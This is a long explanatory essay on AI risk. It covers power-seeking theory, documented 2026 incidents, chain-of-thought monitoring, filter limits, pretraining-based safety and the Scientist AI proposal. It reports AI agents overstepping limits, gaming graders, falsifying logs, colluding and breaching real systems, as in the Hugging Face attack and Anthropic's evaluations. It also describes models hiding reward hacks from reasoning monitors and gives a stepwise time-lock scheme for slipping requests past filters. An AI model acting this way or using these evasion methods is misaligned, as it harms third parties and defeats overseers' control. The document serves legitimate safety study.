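The theorem counts possible reward functions, but developers don't choose theirs at random. They can reward an agent for accepting shutdown. *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (2021) points out that any particular optimal policy is not guaranteed to keep more options open. "Power" here also covers much that is harmless, such as buying a refundable ticket to keep more travel options open. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that the theorem does not support the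 further claim that AI systems would pursue their goals in catastrophic ways.

The original theorem also assumes that the agent finds the best possible policy, which no real model does. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) removes this assumption and extends the result to many kinds of decision-making that someone can redirect from one outcome to another by changing a setting, such as the reward. If the system can reach more outcomes by gaining power than without it, most settings will still lead it to gain power.

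Trained models may not work like this. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies the prediction to them only "insofar as learned policies optimize the reward function they were trained on". A reward strengthens the behaviour that led to it, but this need not produce a system that ranks all outcomes by reward and consistently picks the best one. It could instead produce a collection of habits that vary by situation.

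Bengio expects larger models trained for longer to get better at finding actions that achieve their goals. He therefore recommends predicting what more capable agents will do by asking what a rational goal-seeker would do. His expectation is uncertain, and the best-documented incident of 2026 only partly supports it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. It ran a set of tasks called ExploitGym in computer environments it had tried to isolate from the internet and from each other. Each agent had to exploit one specified flaw and retrieve a secret code as proof.

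METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), done with a researcher from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 of the agents had discovered a way to communicate and sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Roughly 700 of them took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

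Many of the agents had impossible tasks. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of its target programs cannot be broken into through the specified flaw. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board were among those 198.

Within hours, the agents found a way to work out the secret codes without breaking into anything. But they expected an automated grader to read the records of their work and reject codes obtained that way, so they spent most of the following days trying to make the cheating look legitimate. Some learned to falsify parts of the records, and about 7% of those METR examined contained small tests of doing so.

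The attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to learn how the grader worked. METR used AI to classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, and an agent could have several:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
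| Helping other agents or the group | 21 |

OpenAI's grader never checked how an agent obtained its code. The agents could have received full marks by submitting the codes they already had.

The agents divided the work among themselves. One agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and the recipients often passed parts on to others. The agents developed standard words for claiming a job, calling a pause or objecting to a plan. Some agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own attempts, so that others could learn from the results. The coordination was far from perfect. Groups got in each other's way, and one agent told others to prepare for a wave of system resets that never came.

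Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One noted that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems, then continued once another agent had posted "GO". A few refused to take part. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in, some perhaps only briefly. That figure is weak evidence about OpenAI's agents in general, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands and those on the board were mostly already looking for ways to cheat.

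An agent that consistently maximised its own score would not have given up its own attempt for the sake of other agents. Bengio argues that agents have reason to cooperate when their goals overlap, but METR found that most agents shared discoveries freely even when this had no clear benefit for their own task. OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication developed from training in which it had allowed agents to work together.

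Yet the agents did gather credentials, access and tools because these might be useful for many purposes, much as the argument for instrumental goals predicts. Such goals can evidently appear in systems too inconsistent to satisfy the theorem's assumptions. This weakens the theorem as an explanation for these goals, but it also means that we cannot rely on inconsistency to prevent them.

OpenAI also found evidence for the earlier steps of the causal explanation. During a training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and grading code, and the training reinforced this behaviour. OpenAI says only that this reinforcement may have contributed to the attack. METR could not check because its agreement with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose in training. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and could not run the research model. They also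 had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, for much of the reading.

### When OpenAI's staff noticed

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists, by date, several earlier chances staff had to stop the agents. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and others reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. The staff who responded traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using a shared service as a message board, but advised that the run did not have to stop.

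On 4 July, the agents' heavy traffic took that service down. Staff rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and restarted the tests on 7 July. The agents had a new message board the next day. They broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, then turned back to OpenAI's network and gained full control of a research cluster.

A security alert on 19 July led to a broader investigation, and on 20 July staff connected the activity to an intrusion that Hugging Face had publicly disclosed four days earlier. OpenAI had a system for monitoring what its models write in their reasoning, but was not using it on these tests. OpenAI says the system's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

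### What unusual test conditions excuse

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The models' instructions described their environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them online.

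Each of the three models reacted differently to signs that its target was real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised this in all four of its runs and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 wrote that publishing its malicious software would be wrong on the real internet, but then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. Fifteen real systems ran the software. A newer research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real.

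Anthropic regards these cases as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, and says it saw no model pursuing a goal of its own. The false instructions excuse much of what the models did, but they don't excuse Opus 4.7 for continuing after it recognised that the company was real. Lu and Bengio read the models' written reasoning more harshly, as showing that many of the agents had some sense that they were doing wrong and rationalised it.

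Lu and Bengio also describe a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which an agent tried to get malicious code into a real public project. It invented several online identities to support the change and kept pressing the project's maintainer to accept it, even after someone had identified the code as harmful. The agents in this test had internet access on purpose, so a configuration error doesn't explain the behavior.

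OpenAI's agents had impossible tasks, very long running times and fewer safeguards than its public products, and their job was to break into things. These conditions gave them more opportunity and more reason to cheat, and probably explain much of the scale of the attack. When OpenAI later repeated the tests with ChatGPT's usual harness and instructions, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than 100-fold. But the agents had been clearly told to use only the specified flaw, and many wrote that they were going beyond their task, so the conditions had not misled them about what was allowed.

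The gym-booking agent was in ordinary use, with an ordinary, achievable task and no instruction to attack anything. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that it exploited a security flaw to book its user into classes months beyond the normal limit, and later removed a stranger from the waiting list. The harm was small. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), the country's cybersecurity agency, cites the case as an example of the risk of specification gaming, which it describes as taking shortcuts that technically achieve an objective but conflict with what the user meant.

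None of these cases shows how common such behaviour is. The Decoder reports that in May 2026, METR documented 44 incidents in which AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had deliberately acted against their users' intentions. To calculate a rate, we would need to know how many tasks the agents had carried out.

### Research agents in the laboratory

The agents in these incidents could act only through computers. *Risks of AI scientists* (Tang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examines research agents that also control laboratory equipment. A wrong setting can cause an explosion, and a wrong command to a robotic arm can spill a dangerous chemical. Mishandling a pathogen could endanger people outside the laboratory.

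An agent can also follow every step of a procedure correctly and still produce a toxic gas that an experienced chemist might have foreseen. If its score depends only on how much of the desired compound it makes, producing the gas does not lower that score. Tang and colleagues add that agents often cannot tell whether a task is possible and keep trying one approach after another. In a chemistry laboratory, that might mean raising the temperature or using a more reactive ingredient.

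People may also misuse such agents deliberately. Someone who wants a dangerous substance can ask for several harmless-looking components in separate requests and combine them later. An agent that judges each request in isolation would have no reason to refuse any of them.

Research agents depend on published work too, and some of it is false. Tang and colleagues cite research in which language models generated fake medical papers that corrupted knowledge graphs, which are databases that link facts about, for example, drugs and diseases. An agent that relies on a corrupted database could choose the wrong drug to test, and if it publishes its conclusions, other agents may rely on them.

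Tang and colleagues describe possible hazards but do not estimate how likely they are. Several would remain even if training never produced an unintended goal. For example, an agent that does exactly what its user wants can still poison someone if it doesn't know that two chemicals react, or has read, wrongly, that they don't.

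## Whether safety added after training lasts as well as safety put in early

The argument's sixth step is that attempts to correct a system after training may fail. Developers usually teach a model to behave safely in post-training, after it has acquired most of its abilities, and then add filters and monitors around it. They could start earlier by choosing the pretraining data with safety in mind. There are good theoretical reasons to doubt the late methods, but several also apply to early safety measures, and the experimental results are too mixed to establish this step.

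### Training that covers too little

Pachocki describes two main ways of training models to behave well. In the first, another AI system usually judges the model's actions against written principles, and the model earns rewards for following them. This can work very well in the average case, but it depends heavily on which situations the training covered. Suppose an assistant earns rewards for asking permission before it spends money, deletes a file or sends an email. It might learn to ask only before those three actions, or before anything that somebody could object to. Both habits earn the same reward in training and differ only in situations the training didn't cover, such as one involving a stranger's gym reservation.

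Pachocki's own example is the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents followed the rule against trying to manipulate people into giving them access, but they did other things that went against the spirit of what they had learned in other settings.

The second way relies on what the model picked up in pretraining. Developers add texts that encourage good behaviour, or train the model to draw on the better-behaved characters it has read about. Good habits from pretraining may not survive later training, however. If developers then train the model hard on very difficult objectives, Pachocki writes, it can slip into motivated reasoning, which still sounds aligned but justifies whatever gets the task done. He thinks recent security incidents with another company's model were probably an example. Claude Mythos 5, which reasoned its way to the conclusion that the real internet was a simulation,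 would fit that description.

Research on what post-training changes inside a model gives more specific reasons to doubt that safety added late will last. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2023 finding that fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of examples, rarely removes an ability. It usually adds a thin "wrapper" over the ability, and a little more fine-tuning can bring the ability back. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) cites research suggesting that safety training mainly changes the first few words of an answer, so someone who gets a model past its opening refusal may receive the rest.

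*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* cites a 2024 experiment with a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave only when its prompt contains a certain trigger. Three standard kinds of safety training, used together, could fail to remove it. The researchers planted the backdoor deliberately, so the experiment shows that a fault can survive later safety training, but it doesn't show that ordinary training produces such faults.

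In *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, Quan Cheng (2026) compares alignment training to education, which can reduce crime but not eliminate it. He argues that a capable model could learn to act as if it were aligned, and that nobody could tell the difference because people cannot write down its most valuable abilities as readable rules. Cheng offers no experiments, and his argument sets too high a bar for detecting deception. A bank can catch a dishonest clerk by auditing the accounts, without fully understanding how the clerk thinks. If the argument were sound, it would apply to early training as much as to late training.

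### Reading the model's reasoning

No training covers every situation, so developers also need to notice when it fails. OpenAI mainly does this by monitoring the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The company trains models on the results of that reasoning but tries not to reward or penalise the reasoning itself, so that a model has no direct incentive to leave a bad plan out of it.

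Pachocki says OpenAI can rely on this less and less. An agent's reasoning is now mixed with messages to people, tools and other agents, and OpenAI does have to supervise many of those messages. Models are also getting better at controlling their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing any.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes safety tests of a model released in September, gives some evidence of this. The UK's AI Security Institute suggests that the newer model may be able to do tasks about ten times as long as before without written reasoning. In one test, telling Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning could make it write much less, which occasionally got it past a monitor that saw only the reasoning.

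Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally also applied to the model's reasoning. According to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent over the run, while signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs in the solutions track the number of hacks, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1).

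Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty made the model hide its hacks.

Avoiding Google's mistake may not be enough, however. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on Astra's reasoning, yet Astra's control over that reasoning still increased during reinforcement learning, and the company has not found the cause. Vincent Cheng says that Gemini 3.1 Pro controls its reasoning better than any current model, and that nobody knew this when it was released because the relevant test did not exist. Users can therefore overestimate a monitor's reliability for a long time.

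Monitoring a model's reasoning is a late safeguard, but a company that plans to rely on it still has to train the model in a way that keeps the reasoning informative.

### What a filter cannot catch

A filter is a separate program that checks a user's prompt before it reaches the model, or the model's answer before it reaches the user, and blocks anything harmful. Developers like filters because they can add one without retraining the model, and a small filter takes little compute to run. Ball and colleagues prove that for some models no filter of this kind can work.

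Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a way to lock a message quickly so that nobody can open it without a long computation. In the best-known version, the key is

key = r^(2^t) mod n

where n is the product of two prime numbers and "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. Suppose r = 2, t = 10 and n = 33. Without further information, you find the key by starting from 2 and squaring ten times, keeping only the remainder after division by 33 at each step. This gives 4, 16, 25, 31, 4, 16, 25, 31, 4 and finally 16.

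The puzzle's maker knows that 33 = 3 × 11, which allows a shortcut. Multiply (3 − 1) by (11 − 1) to get 20. Dividing 2^10 = 1,024 by 20 leaves a remainder of 4, so the key is 2^4 = 16. When n is this small, anyone can find the factors. With primes hundreds of digits long and t in the billions, the maker can still find the key quickly, but everyone else has to do billions of squarings one after another, and extra computers don't help.

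An attacker can use such a puzzle to get a harmful request past a filter:

1. The attacker encrypts the request with the key and packs it with the puzzle into a string that looks random.
2. A text generator normally uses random numbers to choose each word. The attacker runs a harmless generator with this string in place of the random numbers, and gets an ordinary prompt, perhaps a question about roast chicken.
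3. The target model recovers the string from the words of the prompt, solves the puzzle and answers the hidden request.

A filter that runs much faster than the model has no time to solve the puzzle. Without solving it, the filter cannot tell the string from real random numbers, so it cannot tell the attacker's question about chicken from an honest one and would have to block both or neither.

All of this assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, meaning that nobody can find a much faster way to open them. Cryptographers commonly make such assumptions but have not proved them.

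Ball and colleagues' second theorem covers filters that check answers, even those that use more computing power than the model. It assumes that the harm would take far longer to work out than the filter can run, so in practice the harm appears only when someone acts on the answer. Their example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that the company exclude certain clients.

The theorems prove that such models exist, but not that GPT-6 or Gemini is one of them. The target model in the proof has to recover and obey hidden strings. Ball and colleagues concede that this may look contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks, such as the theft of more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum network in 2016.

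Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) also tested two real filters in a later version of the work, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, using 1,097 jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. Llama Guard let 34% through and ShieldGemma 79%. When the researchers disguised the jailbreaks with a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by a fixed number of places in the alphabet, these figures rose to 88% and 92%. Both filters are small and old, and a developer could block all prompts in cipher. The prompts in the proof would be much harder to block because they read like normal text.

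The theorems also do not cover a prompt filter that is as powerful as the model, or a monitor that can inspect the model's internal activity. For this reason, Ball and colleagues want government auditors to have access to models' weights. The theorems concern where a safeguard sits, not when developers add it. They do not rule out late post-training, because it changes the model itself. A small external checker would face the same limits even if its designers had planned it from the start.

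### Faults over fifty generations

If each generation of AI helps to build the next, a small chance of losing safety at each step adds up. Suppose each generation has a 99% chance of passing its safety on intact. The chance that safety survives 50 generations is 0.99^50, or about 61%. At 99.9% per generation, it is about 95%. A safety correction that is good enough for one product may therefore be too weak for a long chain of AIs that each help to build the next.

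This calculation assumes that each generation's risk of failure is independent of the others. But all the generations might use the same method to pass on safety, and it might work or fail for the same reason each time. If there is a 99% chance that the method always works and a 1% chance that it always fails, the chance that safety lasts 50 generations is still 99%.

Backup safeguards provide less protection when they share causes of failure. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* gives the example of ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time, where one success is enough to prevent harm. If they fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If they always fail together, the chance is one in ten, the same as with a single technique.

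The risk per generation could also change. If it starts at 1% and halves every time, because better AI also improves safety research, the chance that safety lasts indefinitely is about 98%. If it doubles every time, because each new system is harder to understand, the chance that safety lasts through seven generations is about 18%.

The example also assumes that nobody ever repairs anything. Suppose safety fails with a probability of 1% per generation, but whenever it is missing, developers have a 10% chance of restoring it in the next generation. The probability that a given generation is safe then settles at

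0.10 / (0.10 + 0.01) ≈ 91%

however long the chain continues. If developers have a 50% chance of restoring it, the figure is 98%. This is much less alarming than 61% and falling, but it requires people to notice the fault and still be able to fix it. If an unsafe generation did the checking, or a single lapse caused irreversible harm, the original calculation would be closer to the truth.

Nobody has measured any of these probabilities, so the example shows only how much depends on them. Nor does it favour early safety by itself, because a model pretrained from scratch inherits none of its predecessor's weights, and whoever builds it has to choose the data carefully again. AIDE² avoided this problem only because it left the models unchanged and rewrote the code around them.

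### Removing dangerous knowledge

The clearest experimental evidence for putting safety in early comes from removing dangerous knowledge from training data. O'Brien and colleagues pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, some on ordinary text and some on text with most documents related to biological threats removed. Their stronger filter dropped any document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the main pretraining documents. A more selective version used a small classifier to recheck flagged documents. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

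O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on text about biological threats. The filtered models substantially resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens, whereas people can consistently undo existing post-training safeguards within several hundred steps. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities in the filtered models.

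In this case, safety put in early clearly lasted longer than safety added after training. But the attack used only 300 million tokens, equal to about 0.05% of the models' training data, and an attacker with more time and data could go further.

Leaving knowledge out of training also has a serious limit, because the model can still use the missing facts if someone puts them in the prompt. Circuit breaking, a defence added late, scrambles the model's internal activity when it processes harmful material. It helped with this weakness, so the early and late defences complemented each other. But none of the defences withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplying the facts.

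This limit matters especially for a research agent, because looking things up is part of its job. Filtering is also less suited to preventing unwanted goals. A model that is never shown the recipe for a toxin may never learn it, but it can learn through trial and error to look for the grader, without reading about the idea first.

Developers can also put safety in early by adding material to the training data. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini and colleagues (2025) filtered the data, rewrote harmful web text in a safer form and added examples of refusals. The success rate of harmful requests fell from 38.8% to 8.4%. O'Brien and colleagues, however, reported negative results when they tried synthetic documents (training texts written by AI) at scale.

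### Showing a model how AI systems behave

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, used synthetic documents for a different purpose and got much better results. They tested whether a model behaves worse because it was trained on so many stories and articles about AI behaving badly. They pretrained four models of the same size as O'Brien's, changing only the material about AI. For two of them, about 1% of the training text was extra documents about AI systems making bad or good choices.

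The test had 4,174 questions, each with a situation and two possible actions. In one question, the model has to design its successor and can either pass on the goals in the developers' specification or secretly make the successor loyal to the model's own values. The table gives the share of questions on which each model chose the misaligned action before any post-training. The extra documents described situations like those in the first group of questions but not those in the second.

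| Material about AI in pretraining | Similar situations in the documents | No matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most material about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples helped far more than removing bad ones. The improvement also carried over to the second group, so the model had not just memorised the right answers.

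Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training, and the effect of the early documents lasted. With an added instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one trained on documents about aligned AI. The early documents also had little effect on general ability, lowering average performance on seven tests by at most four percentage points.

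This comparison of early and late safety was unfair, though, because the extra documents dealt with deception and the pursuit of power, the subjects of the test, while most of the safety examples in post-training dealt with toxic language and dangerous requests. A fairer experiment would give two models the same documents, one early and the other late. Tice and colleagues came closer to this by adding documents only in the last 10% of pretraining, which gave most of the benefit. So whether a model reads this material matters much more than whether it reads it from the beginning.

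Another result suggests that early faults don't always persist. The model trained on extra documents about misaligned AI was the worst of the four before post-training, but afterwards it did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that clear early examples of bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target later. However, they found that some other ways of adding such documents made the final model worse.

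All these results come from a small model answering multiple-choice questions. They measure what the model predicts an AI assistant would do, which may differ from what a large agent does after a day of failed attempts at a hard task.

### When late training makes things worse

Post-training can introduce faults as well as remove them. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic's researchers gave a model documents that described ways to reward hack, then trained it on coding tasks from the company's real training process. Once the model hacked successfully in more than 2% of attempts, its misalignment scores began to rise on all six of the researchers' other tests. Those scores did not rise in a comparison run that used the same tasks but penalised reward hacking.

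Ordinary safety training afterwards only partly repaired the damage. The model behaved well in chat-like conversations, which resembled that training, but remained misaligned on some tasks where it acted as an agent. This is the coverage problem Pachocki describes. More varied safety training worked better, so the failure came from what the late training covered, not just from its timing.

A smaller test on synthetic tasks found a similar spread. Fine-tuning a model on tasks where reward hacking did only minor harm raised its rate of successful hacking from 28% to 78% on tasks where hacking would do serious harm. The two sets of tasks were very similar in structure, so the step from minor to serious harm was smaller than it would be in real work.

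Reinforcement learning doesn't always have such large effects. Google's researchers took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained and gave them supervised fine-tuning, the part of post-training in which a model imitates good answers. The result suggested that most of the finished models' safety-relevant properties came from these two stages rather than from reinforcement learning. The researchers had not expected this and do not claim it holds for other companies' models or for later versions of Gemini.

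### What a new model can put right

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is the best evidence that developers can correct serious faults from one model to the next. OpenAI compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack on Hugging Face. It gave both models some of the hardest ExploitGym tasks and planted a second copy of the secret code in a system they were not supposed to touch. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol mounted a substantial attack on that system in 55.4% of attempts. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned task legitimately 1.3% of the time. OpenAI says it built no training tasks to target this test, though its training did penalise cheating on other tasks.

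OpenAI also replayed 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to coding agents. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times with Astra (0.063% of tasks) and 73 times with Sol (0.135%). In one case, Astra was investigating duplicate notifications when it extracted a secret access token from a running service and used it to read messages without asking.

These improvements do not show that safety added late is enough, because OpenAI changed training at many stages, from the mix of pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning. OpenAI does not say how much each change contributed.

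Another of OpenAI's tests separates the effects of training from those of later measures more clearly. Models worked in realistic workplace software, with ambiguous instructions and other traps, and OpenAI counted unintended outcomes such as leaked data or unauthorised purchases. Sol caused such outcomes in 18.8% of cases. When OpenAI added written instructions about when to ask for the user's approval, this fell to 8.0%, and unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4%. Astra's overall rate was 3.4% without the instructions and 3.0% with them. A few lines of instructions added after training can prevent much of the harm from a badly behaved model, but in this test a better-trained model caused less harm even without them.

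Tests by the AI Security Institute were less reassuring. The institute put Astra in simulated security exercises where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, in some cases using false identities to get malicious code into other people's software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs. Clear instructions greatly reduced the attacks, but nobody can write an explicit rule for every situation. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, so it is unclear whether it would have attacked real targets.

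Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. But in about half of all samples at the highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned that it might be in a test. Apollo therefore doesn't regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence that Astra is aligned. OpenAI could partly check for this problem in the replayed coding tasks by leaving out those where either model's reasoning showed awareness that it might be in a test. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol in the remaining tasks.

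This case corresponds to a single step between generations in the compounding example, and safety improved on most of OpenAI's measures. Developers knew about the earlier model's faults because an attack had exposed them. A fault that nobody notices, in a model whose reasoning reveals less, would be harder to fix.

### The comparison with software

People who want safety built in often appeal to a rule from computer security that security can't be added at the end. Software engineers have a related belief that a fault becomes much harder to fix the longer it stays in a project. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies et al., 2016) tested this belief against records from 171 software projects and found that fixing faults late did not consistently or substantially take more effort than fixing them early. The projects followed an unusually disciplined development method, so the finding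 may not apply to careless ones, but it does show that delay doesn't always make faults much harder to fix.

The comparison between software and AI is weak for two reasons. First, a programmer who finds a fault can usually change the lines of code that cause it and test whether the program now works, but a model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers, and developers usually cannot identify which ones cause a fault. Second, a repair that takes little work may or may not last. Fine-tuning a model takes little compute, and O'Brien and colleagues' results show that someone else can also undo it with little compute.

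Mistakes in pretraining, however, can be very expensive to correct at the source. Tice and colleagues used about 20,000 hours of chip time for each pretraining run, and their model was far smaller than the leading ones. A company that finds a fault in its pretraining data after a run of several months will be tempted to patch the model instead of starting again, which is a good reason to take care early even if late patches often work.

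The rule from computer security is most convincing for models whose weights anyone can download. Users can retrain such a model however they like, so a safeguard that several hundred steps of fine-tuning can remove gives little protection. The developer also cannot recall the copies to add a better safeguard. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can still correct it or switch it off if somebody notices the problem in time.

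## A predictor designed to have no goals of its own

Scientist AI is a proposal to prevent unintended goals by never training the central model to act. Yoshua Bengio and others proposed it in 2025 in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. That version combined a model that generates theories to explain data with a second that answers questions by weighing those theories. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues turned it into a more detailed design with a mathematical argument for its safety. Most of them work at LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal that Bengio founded in June 2025.

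The proposal grew out of work on "oracles", AI systems that only answer questions. Earlier researchers usually imagined a finished superintelligence, which might already have goals, and looked for ways to contain it. Bengio and colleagues want to train the system so that it is very unlikely to develop preferences at all.

### Predicting an agent and being one

A police analyst can predict where a burglar will strike next without wanting to steal anything. Pretraining makes it harder to separate predicting an action from taking it, because a language model predicts what a person would write by writing it. If a model with access to a computer continued the earlier story of the assistant due to be replaced on Monday, it might write commands that copy actual files. Scientist AI's central model, the Predictor, would instead take the statement "the assistant copies its files before Monday" and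 return the probability that it is true, such as 0.3.

*The Scientist AI*, LawZero's overview for general readers (by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues), divides agency into three parts: the actions open to a system, its goal-directedness and its intelligence. It calls for a great deal of intelligence with as little as possible of the other two. It defines a system as goal-directed if the system prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A classifier trained only to match its data has no such preference, but one trained with double weight on one class does. This standard is demanding, since it would count many ordinary spam filters as slightly goal-directed.

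### From sentences to records

Suppose a clinic wants to know whether installing a security patch will make it lose patient records. The software's vendor says the patch is safe, and a user on a support forum says it destroyed a database. Ordinary pretraining would teach a model to produce both kinds of sentence. Scientist AI first rewrites its training data so that each record is true whether or not the speaker was right, a step its designers call contextualisation:

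- The vendor's release notes of 3 March stated that the patch does not affect stored data.
- A user wrote on a support forum on 5 March that the patch had destroyed a database.
- The clinic ran 212 tests on a patched copy of the software, and the copy passed them all.

The first two records are communication acts, which document only that somebody said something, with the source and date. The third uses factual syntax, a separate form that the designers reserve for direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements. They record everything else as a communication act by default. For example, "Red is the best colour" is neither true nor false, but it is true that a particular person said it.

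Fornasiere and colleagues imagine an internet flooded with claims that the Earth is flat. A model trained on that text would tend to repeat the claim, whereas the Predictor, trained on a contextualised dataset, would mainly learn about the people who make it. Likewise, if someone hides a note in the patch telling reviewers to rate it safe, the system receives the note as a record that somebody wrote those words.

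All this depends on a sorting step called contextualisation. Bengio and colleagues specify what it must achieve but do not yet have a complete algorithm for it. A language model's training set is far too large for people to sort by hand, so software would have to do it, and any false claim it labelled as a fact would directly distort the Predictor's predictions.

### Weighing hidden facts

The Predictor's target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that a statement deserves once all the evidence has been taken into account:

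P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n)

Here y is the statement, x is the context supplied with it, and D_n is the dataset of n records. The prior, P_0, gives the probabilities before any data and favours explanations with short descriptions. Nobody can calculate P_n exactly, so the Predictor, Q, is a neural network trained to approximate it.

A second trained component, the Explainer, proposes hidden facts that could account for the records. Whenever someone has made a claim, one of the Explainer's proposals must be that the claim is true. In the clinic example, it must propose that the patch does destroy databases, and it might also propose that the user's disk was failing.

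Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of such patches contain a fault that destroys data. A faulty patch leads to a complaint like this one 60% of the time, and a sound patch 3% of the time, because people sometimes blame a patch for other problems. The probability that this patch is faulty is then

(0.02 × 0.60) / (0.02 × 0.60 + 0.98 × 0.03) ≈ 29%

If a faulty patch would erase the clinic's records half the time, and a sound one would do so once in a thousand installations, the answer to the clinic's question is about 15%. The complaint raised this estimate a great deal, even though the Predictor never assumed the complaint was true. A hundred reposts of the same complaint should add very little, because people could copy it whether or not the patch is faulty.

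The Predictor can answer in a single quick pass, or it can average over several sets of facts from the Explainer. Averaging takes more computation but should give more coherent answers, and the user can read the proposed facts as an explanation.

Bengio and colleagues argue that training would lead the Predictor to learn about patches themselves, and not just what people say about them, because this explains the data more economically. One fault in a patch can explain complaints in five languages, a spike in crash reports and the vendor's later apology, whereas a theory that covers only what people say needs a separate explanation for each. They treat this as an assumption that needs testing. It is most plausible where measurements can eventually check people's claims. Where almost all the evidence is testimony, a mistake that everybody shares can also be an economical explanation. Bengio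 and colleagues do not promise that the system would arrive at moral truth.

### Answering, abstaining and blocking

The 15% is not ready for release, because the answer can change what it predicts. Suppose the clinic will back up its records if it hears a figure above 5%, and a backup cuts the risk of permanent loss to 1%. If the system announces 15%, the true risk becomes 1%. If it announces 1%, the clinic makes no backup and the true risk is 15%. A consistent answer q would have to satisfy

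q = Q(y | x, do(answer = q))

where "do" means that the system actually gives that answer. In this case no such q exists. The design then calls for the answer that misses by the least, which here is just above 5%. The clinic would learn more by asking about its risk without a backup.

Other questions have several consistent answers. A forecast that a bank will probably fail can cause a run that makes it fail, while a reassuring forecast may also prove correct. The scaffold, the ordinary code that calls the Predictor, chooses between them. This choice still influences the world, but the scaffold must make it by explicit rules that people can audit, such as preferring the answer with less predicted harm.

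Before the scaffold releases an answer, it uses the Predictor as a guardrail. The Predictor estimates the probability h of a harm that the designers have specified, once on the assumption that the answer goes out and once on the assumption that it doesn't. The rise in risk is

logit(h if released) − logit(h if withheld), where logit(h) = ln(h / (1 − h))

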